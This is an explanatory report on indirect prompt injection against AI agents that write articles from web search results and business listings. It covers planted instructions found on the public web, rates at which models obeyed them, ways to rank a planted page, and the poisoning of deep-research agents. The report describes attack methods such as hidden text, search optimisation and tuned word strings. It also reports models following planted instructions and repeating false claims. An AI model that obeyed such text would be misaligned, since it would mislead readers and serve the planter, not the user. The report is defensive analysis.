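# Indirect Prompt Injection from Web Search Results and Business Listings in AI Agents That Write Content

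## How content-writing agents work and what indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, and the model follows them even though the user never gave them. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or account, only a way to add text to something the model will later read.

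A content-writing agent is a system built on a language model that searches for material and drafts text for readers, such as a travel guide or a comparison of local firms. Some agents can publish what they write, while others hand a draft to a person. Strangers write much of the material these agents read. Anyone can put up a web page, and a business listing (a business's profile on a map, directory or review platform) mixes text from the owner, the public, the platform and data suppliers.

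### The agent's loop

Suppose the editor of a local website asks such an agent for an article on the best plumbers in a town. The software first combines the request with its developer's standing instructions. In OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, a guide to setting up report-writing agents, the developer writes the agent's role and the type of report in a "system message", which the model receives along with the request.

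The model then writes one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list, and the agent takes, for example, the first ten results. It also gets several listings from a map platform, each with the business's description of itself and a batch of customer reviews. Retrieval is the step that selects which of these pages, snippets and listings go to the model. Software fetches them and converts each page into a page representation, which is the form the model receives. This can be plain text, HTML code, or a snapshot of the page as a browser would show it. The software adds all of this to the prompt, the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions and the editor's request. The model writes a draft, the editor or an automatic check reviews it, and the site publishes it.

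Most of this happens without the editor, who picks neither the queries nor the pages. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model decides when to search, and Anthropic's interface runs the searches and returns the results. This cycle may repeat several times before the model gives a final answer with cited sources. Agents can also read far more than ten results and a handful of listings. Temporal's *Deep research*, a software vendor's guide to building these agents, says one job can involve dozens of searches and hundreds of documents, and OpenAI's *Deep research* describes models that draw on hundreds of sources for a single report.

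### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The early cases were usually direct injection, in which the user types a command into a chatbot to override the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which the command comes from someone other than the user, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them.

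They argued that a model that retrieves outside text is like a computer that runs code from unknown sources. One delivery method, which they called passive, fits the plumbing article well. The attacker puts text in a public place such as a website or a social media post, perhaps uses search engine optimisation (techniques for raising a page's search ranking), and waits for a model to retrieve it in response to someone's query.

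Greshake and colleagues tested their attacks on mock applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Planted text could make the assistant misreport search results or leave out particular sources. They also found that the model might run further searches for evidence that supported the planted text. This is a problem for a writing agent because its draft could then cite several sources for a point that an attacker chose.

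These demonstrations used products from early 2023, and the team reported no success rates. To avoid placing live attacks on the public web, they tested Bing Chat by opening their own page in Microsoft's browser and letting the assistant read it from the sidebar. The tests showed that a page could steer the assistant once the assistant had read it, but they didn't measure how often the assistant would read a planted page in the first place.

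### Why the model has no dependable boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands in SQL, the language of database queries, into a website form and the database carries them out. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and the visitor's text separately, so that it never interprets the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot enforce this separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised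 queries fixed SQL injection.

Developers use special tags to mark which text in a prompt comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as web search, and training teaches the model to use tool text as information and never to obey it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages in different tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and wrapped them in the tags for tool output. If the tags determined the role, the probes should have registered almost none of this as user text. On the four models tested, the average probability they gave to "user"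 was between 76% and 88%.

So how a passage was written largely overrode its label. A sentence on a plumber's website that reads like an editor's request can register in the model much as the editor's actual request does. The four models had between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the result may not carry over to larger models.

An older study measured the outward behaviour. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treated a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They took a task *s*, a data text *d* and a short extra request *x*, the probe, and defined the separation score as the average of

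D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are. In the first term the probe sits in the data, where the model should merely process it. In the second it belongs to the instruction, and the model should carry it out. A model that just glues its two inputs together gives the same output either way and scores zero.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so they built a test of 9,160 items. Each item includes a probe, a short request whose answer contains a telltale word. In one item, the model is told to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request instead of judging it as part of the passage. The score is based on the items where the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instruction.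 It is the share of those items where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. Every model they tested fell well short of a high score, and better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old. The same paper also gives an example with no attacker, in which a mock email assistant, told only to summarise, read a colleague's polite request for a confirmation and sent one.

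Work from 2026 still treats the problem as open. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics and lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as a research problem. Models ignore many of the commands they come across, but the builder of an agent has no guarantee that a model will ignore the next one.

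### Planted instructions and planted claims

Two kinds of planted text can spoil the plumbing article. A planted instruction tells the AI system to do something, such as recommend one firm or ignore the other sources. A planted claim is false or slanted text, without any instruction, that the model may repeat as fact, such as a wrong phone number, an invented award, or a review from a made-up customer.

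The distinction between planted instructions and planted claims matters for defence. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop planted instructions without weakening planted claims. A phone number in a listing is data, so a model that copies it into an article is handling it correctly, even if the number is wrong. Checking the number is a separate task from detecting commands. A reader who rings the wrong plumber can't tell which kind of attack was responsible, because a planted instruction may also result only in a false sentence. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers an agent that reads both its conversation with the user and pages from the internet, lists inaccurate answers first among the harms of prompt injection.

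### Who might plant text in the plumbing article

The most likely attacker is one of the plumbers. A listed firm controls its own website, including code that visitors never see, and writes the owner's part of its listing. It wants to be ranked first in the article, and the text it writes may range from ordinary boasting to a command addressed to AI systems.

A rival firm also has its own pages, and it can review its competitors like any member of the public. It gains if the article leaves out a competitor or repeats a fabricated complaint. A fraudster wants readers to call his number. He can set up a site or listing for a firm that does not exist, or try to attach his number to a real one. He has little need to inject instructions if the model will simply copy the number. A prankster has no stake in plumbing and just wants the published article to contain something absurd. He writes in reviews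 and comment threads, where anyone can post.

Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions planted from similar positions on the public web. They sorted about 12,000 cases by whether the text came from the site's operator, a contributor whose material the site hosts (such as a marketplace listing or job advertisement), or a user who left a comment. The aims they found across their wider collection include promoting a product, forcing an AI system to cite a page, and forcing a positive review, any of which a plumber could want.

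### Five steps between planted text and harm

Planted text does no harm by existing. It has to get through five steps, and the chance of harm is the product of the chances at each:

P(harm) = P(stays online) × P(retrieved) × P(survives extraction) × P(followed or repeated) × P(passes review)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

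1. The text stays online long enough for the agent to find it. On a listing this depends on moderation, meaning the platform's checks on submitted text, before or after it appears, and its removal of what breaks the rules. On a firm's own website the firm decides.
2. Retrieval selects the page or listing that holds the text.
3. The text survives the conversion into a page representation. A command in a hidden comment disappears if the software keeps only the visible words. If the text does survive, it enters the prompt. That event is exposure, whether or not the model acts on it.
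4. The model follows the planted instruction or repeats the planted claim. For instructions, the compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model that has read one follows it.
5. The result passes review and the site publishes it.

If, for illustration, the five chances are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, their product is 0.0018, or about one article in 550. This looks like good protection, and nearly all of it comes from the low chances of retrieval (0.1) and compliance (0.05).

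A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If one step lets through at most 1% of planted text whatever the attacker does, at most 1% of it can cause harm, even if every other step fails. This guarantee depends on the 1% limit holding against every attack. A low rate measured against careless attempts doesn't establish that limit, because a more careful attacker may be able to raise the rate.

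An attacker can raise both of the small factors in the example. Search engine optimisation raises the chance of retrieval, and new wording raises compliance. David C warns against filters for known attack phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, framing the same command in many different ways. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts that their probes registered as least like user text and in 70% of those registered as most like it. If the attacker in the invented example raises retrieval to 0.8 and compliance to 0.5, the product goes from 0.0018 to 0.144, or about one article in seven.

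The attacker faces a trade-off because the same text has to get through all five steps. A blunt command might work well on the model but fail to get past a moderator. A planted claim written as an ordinary review may pass moderation more easily, but it then has to compete with claims about the same firm in other sources.

The formula also describes only one route, but the plumbing article has more than a dozen, one for each search result and listing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Strict moderation of listings can tightly limit what arrives through listings, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from publishing the same phone number on his own website. An editor who checks every number against a trade register before publication covers both routes,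 because nothing the fraudster writes on a web page changes the register.

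## Instructions to AI systems found on the public web

Website owners, job advertisers and commenters have put instructions to AI systems on thousands of public pages. Most are requests for nonsense or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, and about one in ten is an attempt to promote a person, product or page. Khodayari and colleagues published the full counts behind these figures. Google and two security companies have also described the instructions they found, but without totals.

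### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The team processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over so many pages would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for telltale phrases instead. They collected phrases from earlier research and published attacks and added reworded versions, for a total of 3,963. Many of these tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The search returned 27,860 matches.

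A match alone is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped matches that shared wording and position, opened representative pages in a browser, and individually checked any matches that were still unclear. Two reviewers split the work and kept a match only if it functioned as an instruction to a machine rather than a quotation or explanation. They kept 12,075 matches, or 43%.

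The team exempted HTTP headers from this review. These are lines of technical information that a web server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. The team counted every match in a header as genuine because such phrases have no standard use there. The rule seems safe, but headers hold 7,887 of the study's cases, so about half of the final total depends on it.

The team also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet by IP address, to reach servers that no web page links to. This added 3,312 cases and brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The extra cases can't show how common instructions are, because the team asked these services only for matching pages. In Common Crawl alone, the team found instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

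An agent that read 100 random pages for each article would come across such a page in about one article in 1,240. Real agents read pages that a search engine ranks highly, so their rate could be higher or lower. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than further down the popularity ranking, with a cluster between the 100,000th and the millionth place. A search for a well-known bank probably leads to the most popular sites, while a search for plumbers in a small town is more likely to lead to lower-ranked sites or ones too small to be ranked. Even among the more popular sites, those for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone service had raised rates.

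### Who planted them

Site operators wrote 9,731 of the 12,075 Common Crawl cases (80.6%), and put more than half of theirs in HTTP headers. Contributors of hosted material such as job advertisements wrote 2,124 (17.6%), and commenters wrote 220 (1.8%).

Comments make up a much larger share when counted by host. The team found operators' instructions on 179 hosts, contributors' on 25 and commenters' on 81, so comments account for 28% of the hosts where it found anything. An operator can add the same header to every page of a site with one change to the server's settings, while a commenter adds text one comment at a time. The 1.8% reflects how easily operators can copy an instruction more than how many sites have commenters who plant them.

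The contributors' cases are the closest in the data to a business listing, because the text appears on someone else's platform. But there are only 25 hosts, so a few platforms could account for most of these cases.

### What the instructions ask for

The researchers also grouped all 15,387 cases by apparent aim. A case can have more than one aim, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Cases | Hosts | What the instructions typically ask for |
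|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, endless repetition, destructive commands |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the text, no reuse of a biography |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale word in a form or application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no evident purpose |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, a citation, a link, a good review |
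| Steal data | 13 | 10 | The developer's instructions or secret keys |

Many of the people who write these instructions are defending themselves. A site owner who doesn't want a company to train a model on his writing may add one out of irritation, without meaning to harm anyone's article. These instructions can still damage an article, because an agent that obeys a request to stop reading may leave a relevant firm out of a comparison. Similarly, a word meant to expose automated job applicants could end up in a published guide.

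Reputation manipulation matters most for a content-writing agent because an editor will notice a draft full of random numbers but may well accept one that is slightly too favorable to a particular business. Of the 1,521 cases in this group, 1,040 promote content or a product, 542 try to make the AI system cite a page, and 502 demand a positive review. The citation cases make up more than a third of the group but come from only two hosts, and nearly all of them share one template, which presents the page as the authority on its subject and tells the model to distrust other sources. The demands for positive reviews are fewer but came from 85 hosts, which is better evidence that many people had the idea independently.

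Most of the instructions are copies or near-copies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of all cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. They conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting the common templates. That is true of the instructions they found, but they found them by searching for familiar phrases, which favors familiar wording. The same caution applies to their finding that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's current task outright.

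### Hidden text and how long it lasts

About 70% of the instructions are in places that a browser doesn't display. These include headers, comments in a page's code, descriptive tags, and structured data, which is a machine-readable summary of a page for search engines. An agent that receives only the page's text won't receive instructions in headers.

The other 4,608 instructions were in ordinary page elements, where a visitor might see them. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, the researchers reloaded these pages in an automated browser. They found that 236 of the instructions were visible and another 2,703 were present but concealed, for example by tiny type, overlapping elements, or text in nearly the same colour as the background. The colour test flagged any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, a threshold that accessibility guidelines use for comfortable reading, so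 some of the text counted as concealed may have been faint but legible.

Another 1,583 instructions, or 34%, had disappeared, for reasons including expired listings, changed forms and deleted content. Some might only have seemed missing because the site showed automated browsers a different page, so the team reloaded pages in a normal browser window and checked by hand.

To measure how long instructions persist, the team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an instruction three months before October 2025, 77% six months before and 66% a year before. The sample included only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it missed any that an owner or moderator had removed before then. The figures show that many instructions survive for a year, but they can't be used to estimate how likely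 a new one is to last that long.

Planted text must first stay online to cause harm, and the January check is the better guide to how often it stays up. Slightly under two-thirds of the instructions in ordinary page elements were still there after about three months.

### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow these instructions. They randomly selected 100 distinct instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the raw response including headers, and a snapshot. The researchers read the outputs of all 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising.

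| Page representation | Models followed the instruction | Run ended in an error | Followed, as a share of runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | about 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | about 0.3% |

The first two columns of figures are the team's, and the last is calculated from them. The errors occurred because a page's HTML is much longer than its visible text, and for some models it exceeded the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Those runs produced no usable summary, yet they count as runs in which the model didn't obey. A developer might take the low rate for HTML as a sign of safety and switch to a model with a larger context window, exposing it to instructions that the old model never processed.

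Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so errors don't explain most of the gap between HTML and plain text. The real correction could be larger, because small models had the most trouble with long inputs and also followed the instruction most often. Models of up to 8 billion parameters followed it in 8.0% of their plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

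The team attributes the gap to clues in the HTML, such as a style setting that hides a paragraph, that can show a model the text isn't normal content. Without those clues, the instruction looks like any other sentence in plain text. The results fit this explanation, but the test doesn't rule out other causes. The instruction also makes up a smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text, and a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text altogether.

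Some models recognised an instruction as an attack and mentioned it in their output. The two models with private weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, did this in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did it in 4.8%. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction but still obeyed it, for instance by switching to German or returning the requested output with a warning attached. An agent that can spot planted text may therefore still let it affect a draft, and its warning helps only if software or an editor acts on it.

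The 3.9% for plain text is a compliance rate, not the chance that a writing agent will go wrong, and it could be too low. The researchers drew their sample from all the distinct instructions. If the sample included any from headers, the plain-text version wouldn't have contained them, and those runs would count as resistance even though the model never read the instruction. The scoring may also miss partial effects. A model that summarises a page and adds undeserved praise has arguably followed a reputation instruction while still writing the summary.

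However, many of the sampled instructions were probably jokes or crude attempts at disruption, and a model can easily tell that a demand for random numbers is out of place. The team also tested one page at a time, whereas an agent comparing plumbers would have other sources in its prompt. The result is best read as a measure of how models handle instructions people had already posted, most of which were static and careless. Later tests show that attackers do better when they adapt their wording to a model.

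### What Google and the security companies found

Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages, for known prompt injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fit the rest of the page, and people checked the results. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

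This figure is hard to use without the underlying counts, which Google didn't publish. A 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It's also unclear whether the figure covers the promotional instructions that matter most here, which may have risen faster or not at all. The post labels data theft and destructive commands as malicious, but it doesn't apply that label to search engine optimisation, a separate category in which a business tries to make AI assistants recommend it over its rivals.

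One promotional instruction in Google's post is long and intricate, and seems to have come from an automated search-optimisation tool. A plumber who buys a marketing package could therefore end up with instructions for AI systems on his site without ever having thought of writing them. Google also found site owners who used instructions helpfully, by asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. The rest of what it found was mostly pranks and experiments, with little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods in recent research. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

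*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases. In one, a spa's website contained hidden instructions for AI systems to write only positive things about the business and to compare it favourably with others, which is almost exactly what the self-interested plumber would do. In another, a site impersonating a betting platform displayed footer text that presented it as the official and only trustworthy one, which is close to a planted claim.

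The report also covers an advertisement for military glasses whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first such attack reported in the wild, but knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. The case matters for listings because, if a platform uses a language model to check submitted text, an attacker can include instructions for that model as well as for the agent that reads the listing later.

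*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. The two most relevant to writing agents were promotional. One, in an invisible footer paragraph, told AI systems to credit the site's author by name, point readers to his consulting services, and scatter the word "cows" through the output. The other used near-transparent text to send the user to a particular website. The remaining eight included a request to send $5,000 through PayPal, a donation scam, and a command to delete files, none of which would work on an agent that can only search and write.

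Sewani treats the ten as proof that attackers are actively using the technique. Some read more like the pranks and experiments Google described. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is in a code comment labelled as AI humour, though Sewani suspects the label was meant to mislead anyone inspecting the code. He also calls the invisible redirect one of the most widely deployed patterns. In their larger count, Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same aim 1,262 times, but all on a single host.

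The examples in these reports overlap, so the reports should not be added together. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe the PayPal request, from the same website, and the Unit 42 report and the academic study both include the same joke about printing the word "cabbage" millions of times. The companies behind the Unit 42 and Sewani reports also sell products that detect such attacks, and neither report gives the size of the collection its examples came from.

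The sources disagree most clearly about how often the instructions are visible. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of the cases in its data as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible instructions among 15,387. Part of the gap must come from the thousands of header cases in the second dataset, and the two groups may also have defined visibility differently. Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign, but if a third or more of planted instructions are visible, a filter for hidden text would miss them. Such a filter would be of little use on customer reviews in particular, since reviewers can usually type words but can't choose their colour or size.

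The security company Zscaler has documented two newer campaigns whose operators planted instructions in web pages and pushed those pages up the search rankings to get the instructions read, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

### What these searches miss

Phrase matching finds instructions that are worded like attacks. A plumber could politely ask AI assistants to mention his firm first without using any of the 3,963 phrases. Khodayari and colleagues say that their method can also miss disguised text, instructions in languages other than English and text inside images. It would not catch a site that shows an instruction only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, including the crawler. They call their total a lower bound for these reasons. Phrase matching partly explains why the instructions found on the web seem crude,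 both in their study and in Google's findings.

This kind of search cannot find planted claims, such as false phone numbers, because they contain no telltale phrase. These counts therefore do not measure how common planted claims are.

The searches also provide little evidence about maps and review platforms. Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, and so lacks most social media content. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues say whether the crawl contains map profiles or customer reviews. Platforms often deliver these through apps and APIs (interfaces that programs use to request data from each other), so a crawler that collects ordinary web pages probably misses many of them, though neither team tested this.

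Even where the crawl includes comments and hosted listings, it records only what was online when the crawler visited. The 220 instructions in comments could be all that anyone wrote, or what remained after moderators deleted thousands. Telling which would require knowing how many instructions people submitted and how many stayed up. The platforms are in the best position to count both, because they receive the text before they decide whether to publish it.

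## How a planted page travels from search results into the prompt

Before a model reads a planted page, a search engine has to rank the page highly and the agent's software has to keep the planted text when it converts the page. Ranking is usually harder, because a document that contains only an instruction rarely matches a real query, while common text extractors let most hidden text through.

### From a task to a set of queries

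When an editor asks for an article on the best plumbers in a town, the agent runs several searches. It might start with the town's name and "best plumbers", then search for prices and emergency call-outs, and then look up firms it has read about. An attacker can't know the exact wording in advance because it changes from run to run. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search repeatedly, points out that each further round of retrieval is another chance to encounter planted text. If a planted page had a 5% chance of appearing in each of ten independent searches, it would have about a 40% chance of appearing at least once.

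An agent's searches on one topic aren't independent, though, because they often return the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions across 11 topics. The agents retrieved between 5.9 and 28.4 different URLs per question on average, but often retrieved the same pages from Reddit, YouTube and other sites where the public can post. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that came up for two or more questions. For questions about where to have brunch, STORM had eight of these recurring pages, Co-STORM three and OmniThink one. A planted page that suits the topic may therefore turn up in most of an agent's searches, while additional searches do little to help a page that doesn't.

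Getting a planted page into the results can be much easier for a follow-up search than for the first one. If an early result mentions a plumbing firm that a fraudster invented, and the agent then searches for the firm by name, the fraudster may have written every page that mentions it.

### How search engines score pages

Keyword search counts the words that a query and a page share. A widely used formula, BM25, gives a page this score:

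score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / ( f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × L) )

The sum runs over each word *t* in the query. f(t) is the number of times the word occurs on the page, IDF(t) is larger for words that few pages contain, and L is the page's length divided by the average length. The constant k sets how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off, and b sets how much a long page's score is reduced. With k at a typical value of 1.2 and a page of average length, a word that occurs once adds 1.0 times its IDF to the score. Ten occurrences add 1.96 times its IDF, and the limit is 2.2 times, however often the word is repeated. So an attacker gains more from including every word of the query, especially rare ones such as the town's name, than from writing "plumber" fifty times.

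*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested planted text on systems that feed retrieved documents to a model. Repeating the query's words explained most of the damage to BM25 rankings. The study didn't establish that malicious instructions had any separate effect on ranking.

Embedding search compares meaning instead. A model converts the query and each page into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the search engine ranks pages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A page on blocked drains can then match a query about plumbers without sharing a word with it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, state the condition for entry. If the system passes on the K best documents, planted text *p* gets in for a query *q* when

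sim(E(q), E(p)) > s

where E is the embedding model, sim is the cosine, and s is the similarity of the K-th best clean document.

They tested this with K set to 5 on 11 standard document collections, using 100 queries from each and one planted document per query. A document that held only an instruction never reached the top five. It nearly always reached the top five when the team put a short string of words or word fragments in front of the instruction. They chose the string by automated trial and error to pull the document's vector towards the query's. Ten fragments were enough on most collections, and finding them cost as little as $0.21 per query on a commercial embedding service.

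That result doesn't carry over directly to the open web. The attacker in the test knew the exact query and could use the system's embedding model. Strings built using one small open model reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Web search engines also weigh other signals, such as links from other sites, which a string of well-chosen fragments doesn't improve.

### Why a narrow query is easier to enter

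The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack, so an archive of 8.8 million documents was no safer than one of 36,000. The attack tended to fail when s, the score that the planted document has to beat, was higher. In a medical collection where the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity of about 0.64, the attack never failed. In a large collection of web passages, that average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed.

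A search for someone who repairs oil boilers in a particular village may return only two or three relevant pages, so a new page that answers the query exactly faces little competition.

In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own low-traffic website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that there was almost no search interest in the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

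A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival page that put herself first, but it failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had already repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it false. If he's right, the first person to fill an empty topic has an advantage that grows as others discuss the claim. But this was a stunt with no control, and the answers changed again. Gizmodo later found that Google no longer named him and that ChatGPT treated the story as a joke. The companies may have fixed the problem, or the answers may just reflect news coverage of the hoax.

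### New sites, trusted sites and old domains

The plumber who wants to come first can publish a page like Germain's. Germain recalls a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best of something, cited a company's own list with the company in first place in about 44% of cases. That figure is second-hand, but if it's roughly right, a self-serving page often needs no technical tricks. Such tricks include adjusting the page's title and the placement of search terms, borrowing evidence from other pages, and editing the metadata that a search engine indexes. *SearchInject* (2026) uses these methods to build pages for testing a filter that rejects them before they reach the model.

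An attacker who posts on a site that already ranks well does not have to build a reputation. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by intercepting search results before they reached the agent and adding about 13 words to the entry for one page. For each agent and topic, they chose the page that came up most often, usually a Reddit thread. The altered entry reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs.

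A real attacker would probably achieve lower rates than these. The team picked its target from the agents' own search logs, which an outsider wouldn't have, and its software attached the planted words every time the page came up. A real search engine might show a different sentence from the thread. The post would also have to stay online. Agents also differ greatly in how often they cite sites where the public can post. Across the same questions, such sites made up 12.1% of the citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those by OpenAI's Deep Research.

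Comments and new sites suit different queries. A comment helps the attacker only if people already discuss the topic on a page that search engines rank highly. Questions about cancelling a cable subscription produced dozens of recurring threads, while questions about supplements for weight loss produced almost none, leaving the attacker almost nowhere to comment. Local recommendations are exposed to both routes. An attacker can join busy threads about restaurants in a large city, and a new page about plumbers in a small town can rank because there are so few others.

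An attacker can also take over a site with an existing reputation by breaking into it or registering its domain after the owner lets it lapse. Old links still point to the address, so a search engine may keep ranking it well for a while. Zhang and colleagues mention that a block on public-posting platforms would miss compromised sites, but they didn't test such sites. How often agents read these pages is an open question.

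### What happens when a false page has to compete

*Poisoning the Well*, a research post from the business software company Salesforce, compares placing a document directly in the search results with leaving the search to retrieve it. The planted documents contain false claims rather than instructions. The researchers used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions that take several searches to answer. They ran four other models on the questions, collected wrong answers, and had a language model write authoritative-looking documents supporting them. After quality checks, they had 641 questions, each with a true answer and a planted one.

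The agents ran on gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They used BM25 to search BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents that makes the results repeatable. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer exactly matched the planted one.

In the first experiment, the researchers put the false document directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. About 80% of runs ended in the planted answer, and accuracy fell from more than 20% to nearly zero. The document's position among the five searches made little difference, although the larger model recovered slightly when the document appeared in the fourth or fifth. After reading it, the agents searched much less and reported more confidence in their answers. They seemed to switch from looking for an answer to checking the one they had, and they often kept it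 even when they found nothing to support it.

The researchers then added the false documents to a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and left the agent to find them. With one document tailored to each question, the larger model gave the planted answer in 22.9% of runs, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. In a less targeted version, they split each question into three facts and planted one document per fact, 1,923 in all. This version succeeded in 18.5% of runs.

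So competition removed roughly three-quarters of the attack's success. If the tailored document was as persuasive when it had to compete for its place as when the researchers inserted it directly, the agent would have seen it in about 29% of runs. This is only an estimate, because the document may be less persuasive alongside better evidence.

The agent looks weaker on these questions than it would on easier work. Even with clean sources, it could answer only about a fifth of them, so it rarely had a good answer to compare with the false one. The attacker also knew a lot, because even the less targeted documents were based on facts in the actual questions. On the other hand, the false answer here had to displace the true one, while a false page about a plumbing firm only has to get that firm into an article on the best plumbers, which has room for ten names.

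### What reaches the model after a page ranks

A ranked page still has to pass through the agent's software, and the format it arrives in determines which parts the model can read.

| Page representation | What reaches the model | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippet | A sentence or two, chosen by the search engine | Nearly all of the page |
| Full page as text | Visible words, and words that only styling hides | Code comments, often image descriptions |
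| Raw HTML | Everything in the code, including comments and styling | Material that loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts |
| Structured data | Fields that the site owner filled in for machines | The page that visitors see |
| Screenshot | What a browser displays, including words in pictures | Off-screen and invisible text |

Search snippets are short, so planted words that appear in one make up a large part of what the model reads about that page. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, snippets had about 25 words. Reddit blocks simple download requests, so the three agents normally received only snippets from it. The team also tried complete threads from an archive, with about 130 planted words at the end of each. The planted text was then at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When it reached them, they still named the promoted business or product in 30% to 53% of reports,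 compared with 42% to 62% for snippets when the team targeted the same number of pages. This drop was smaller than the planted text's share of the words would suggest.

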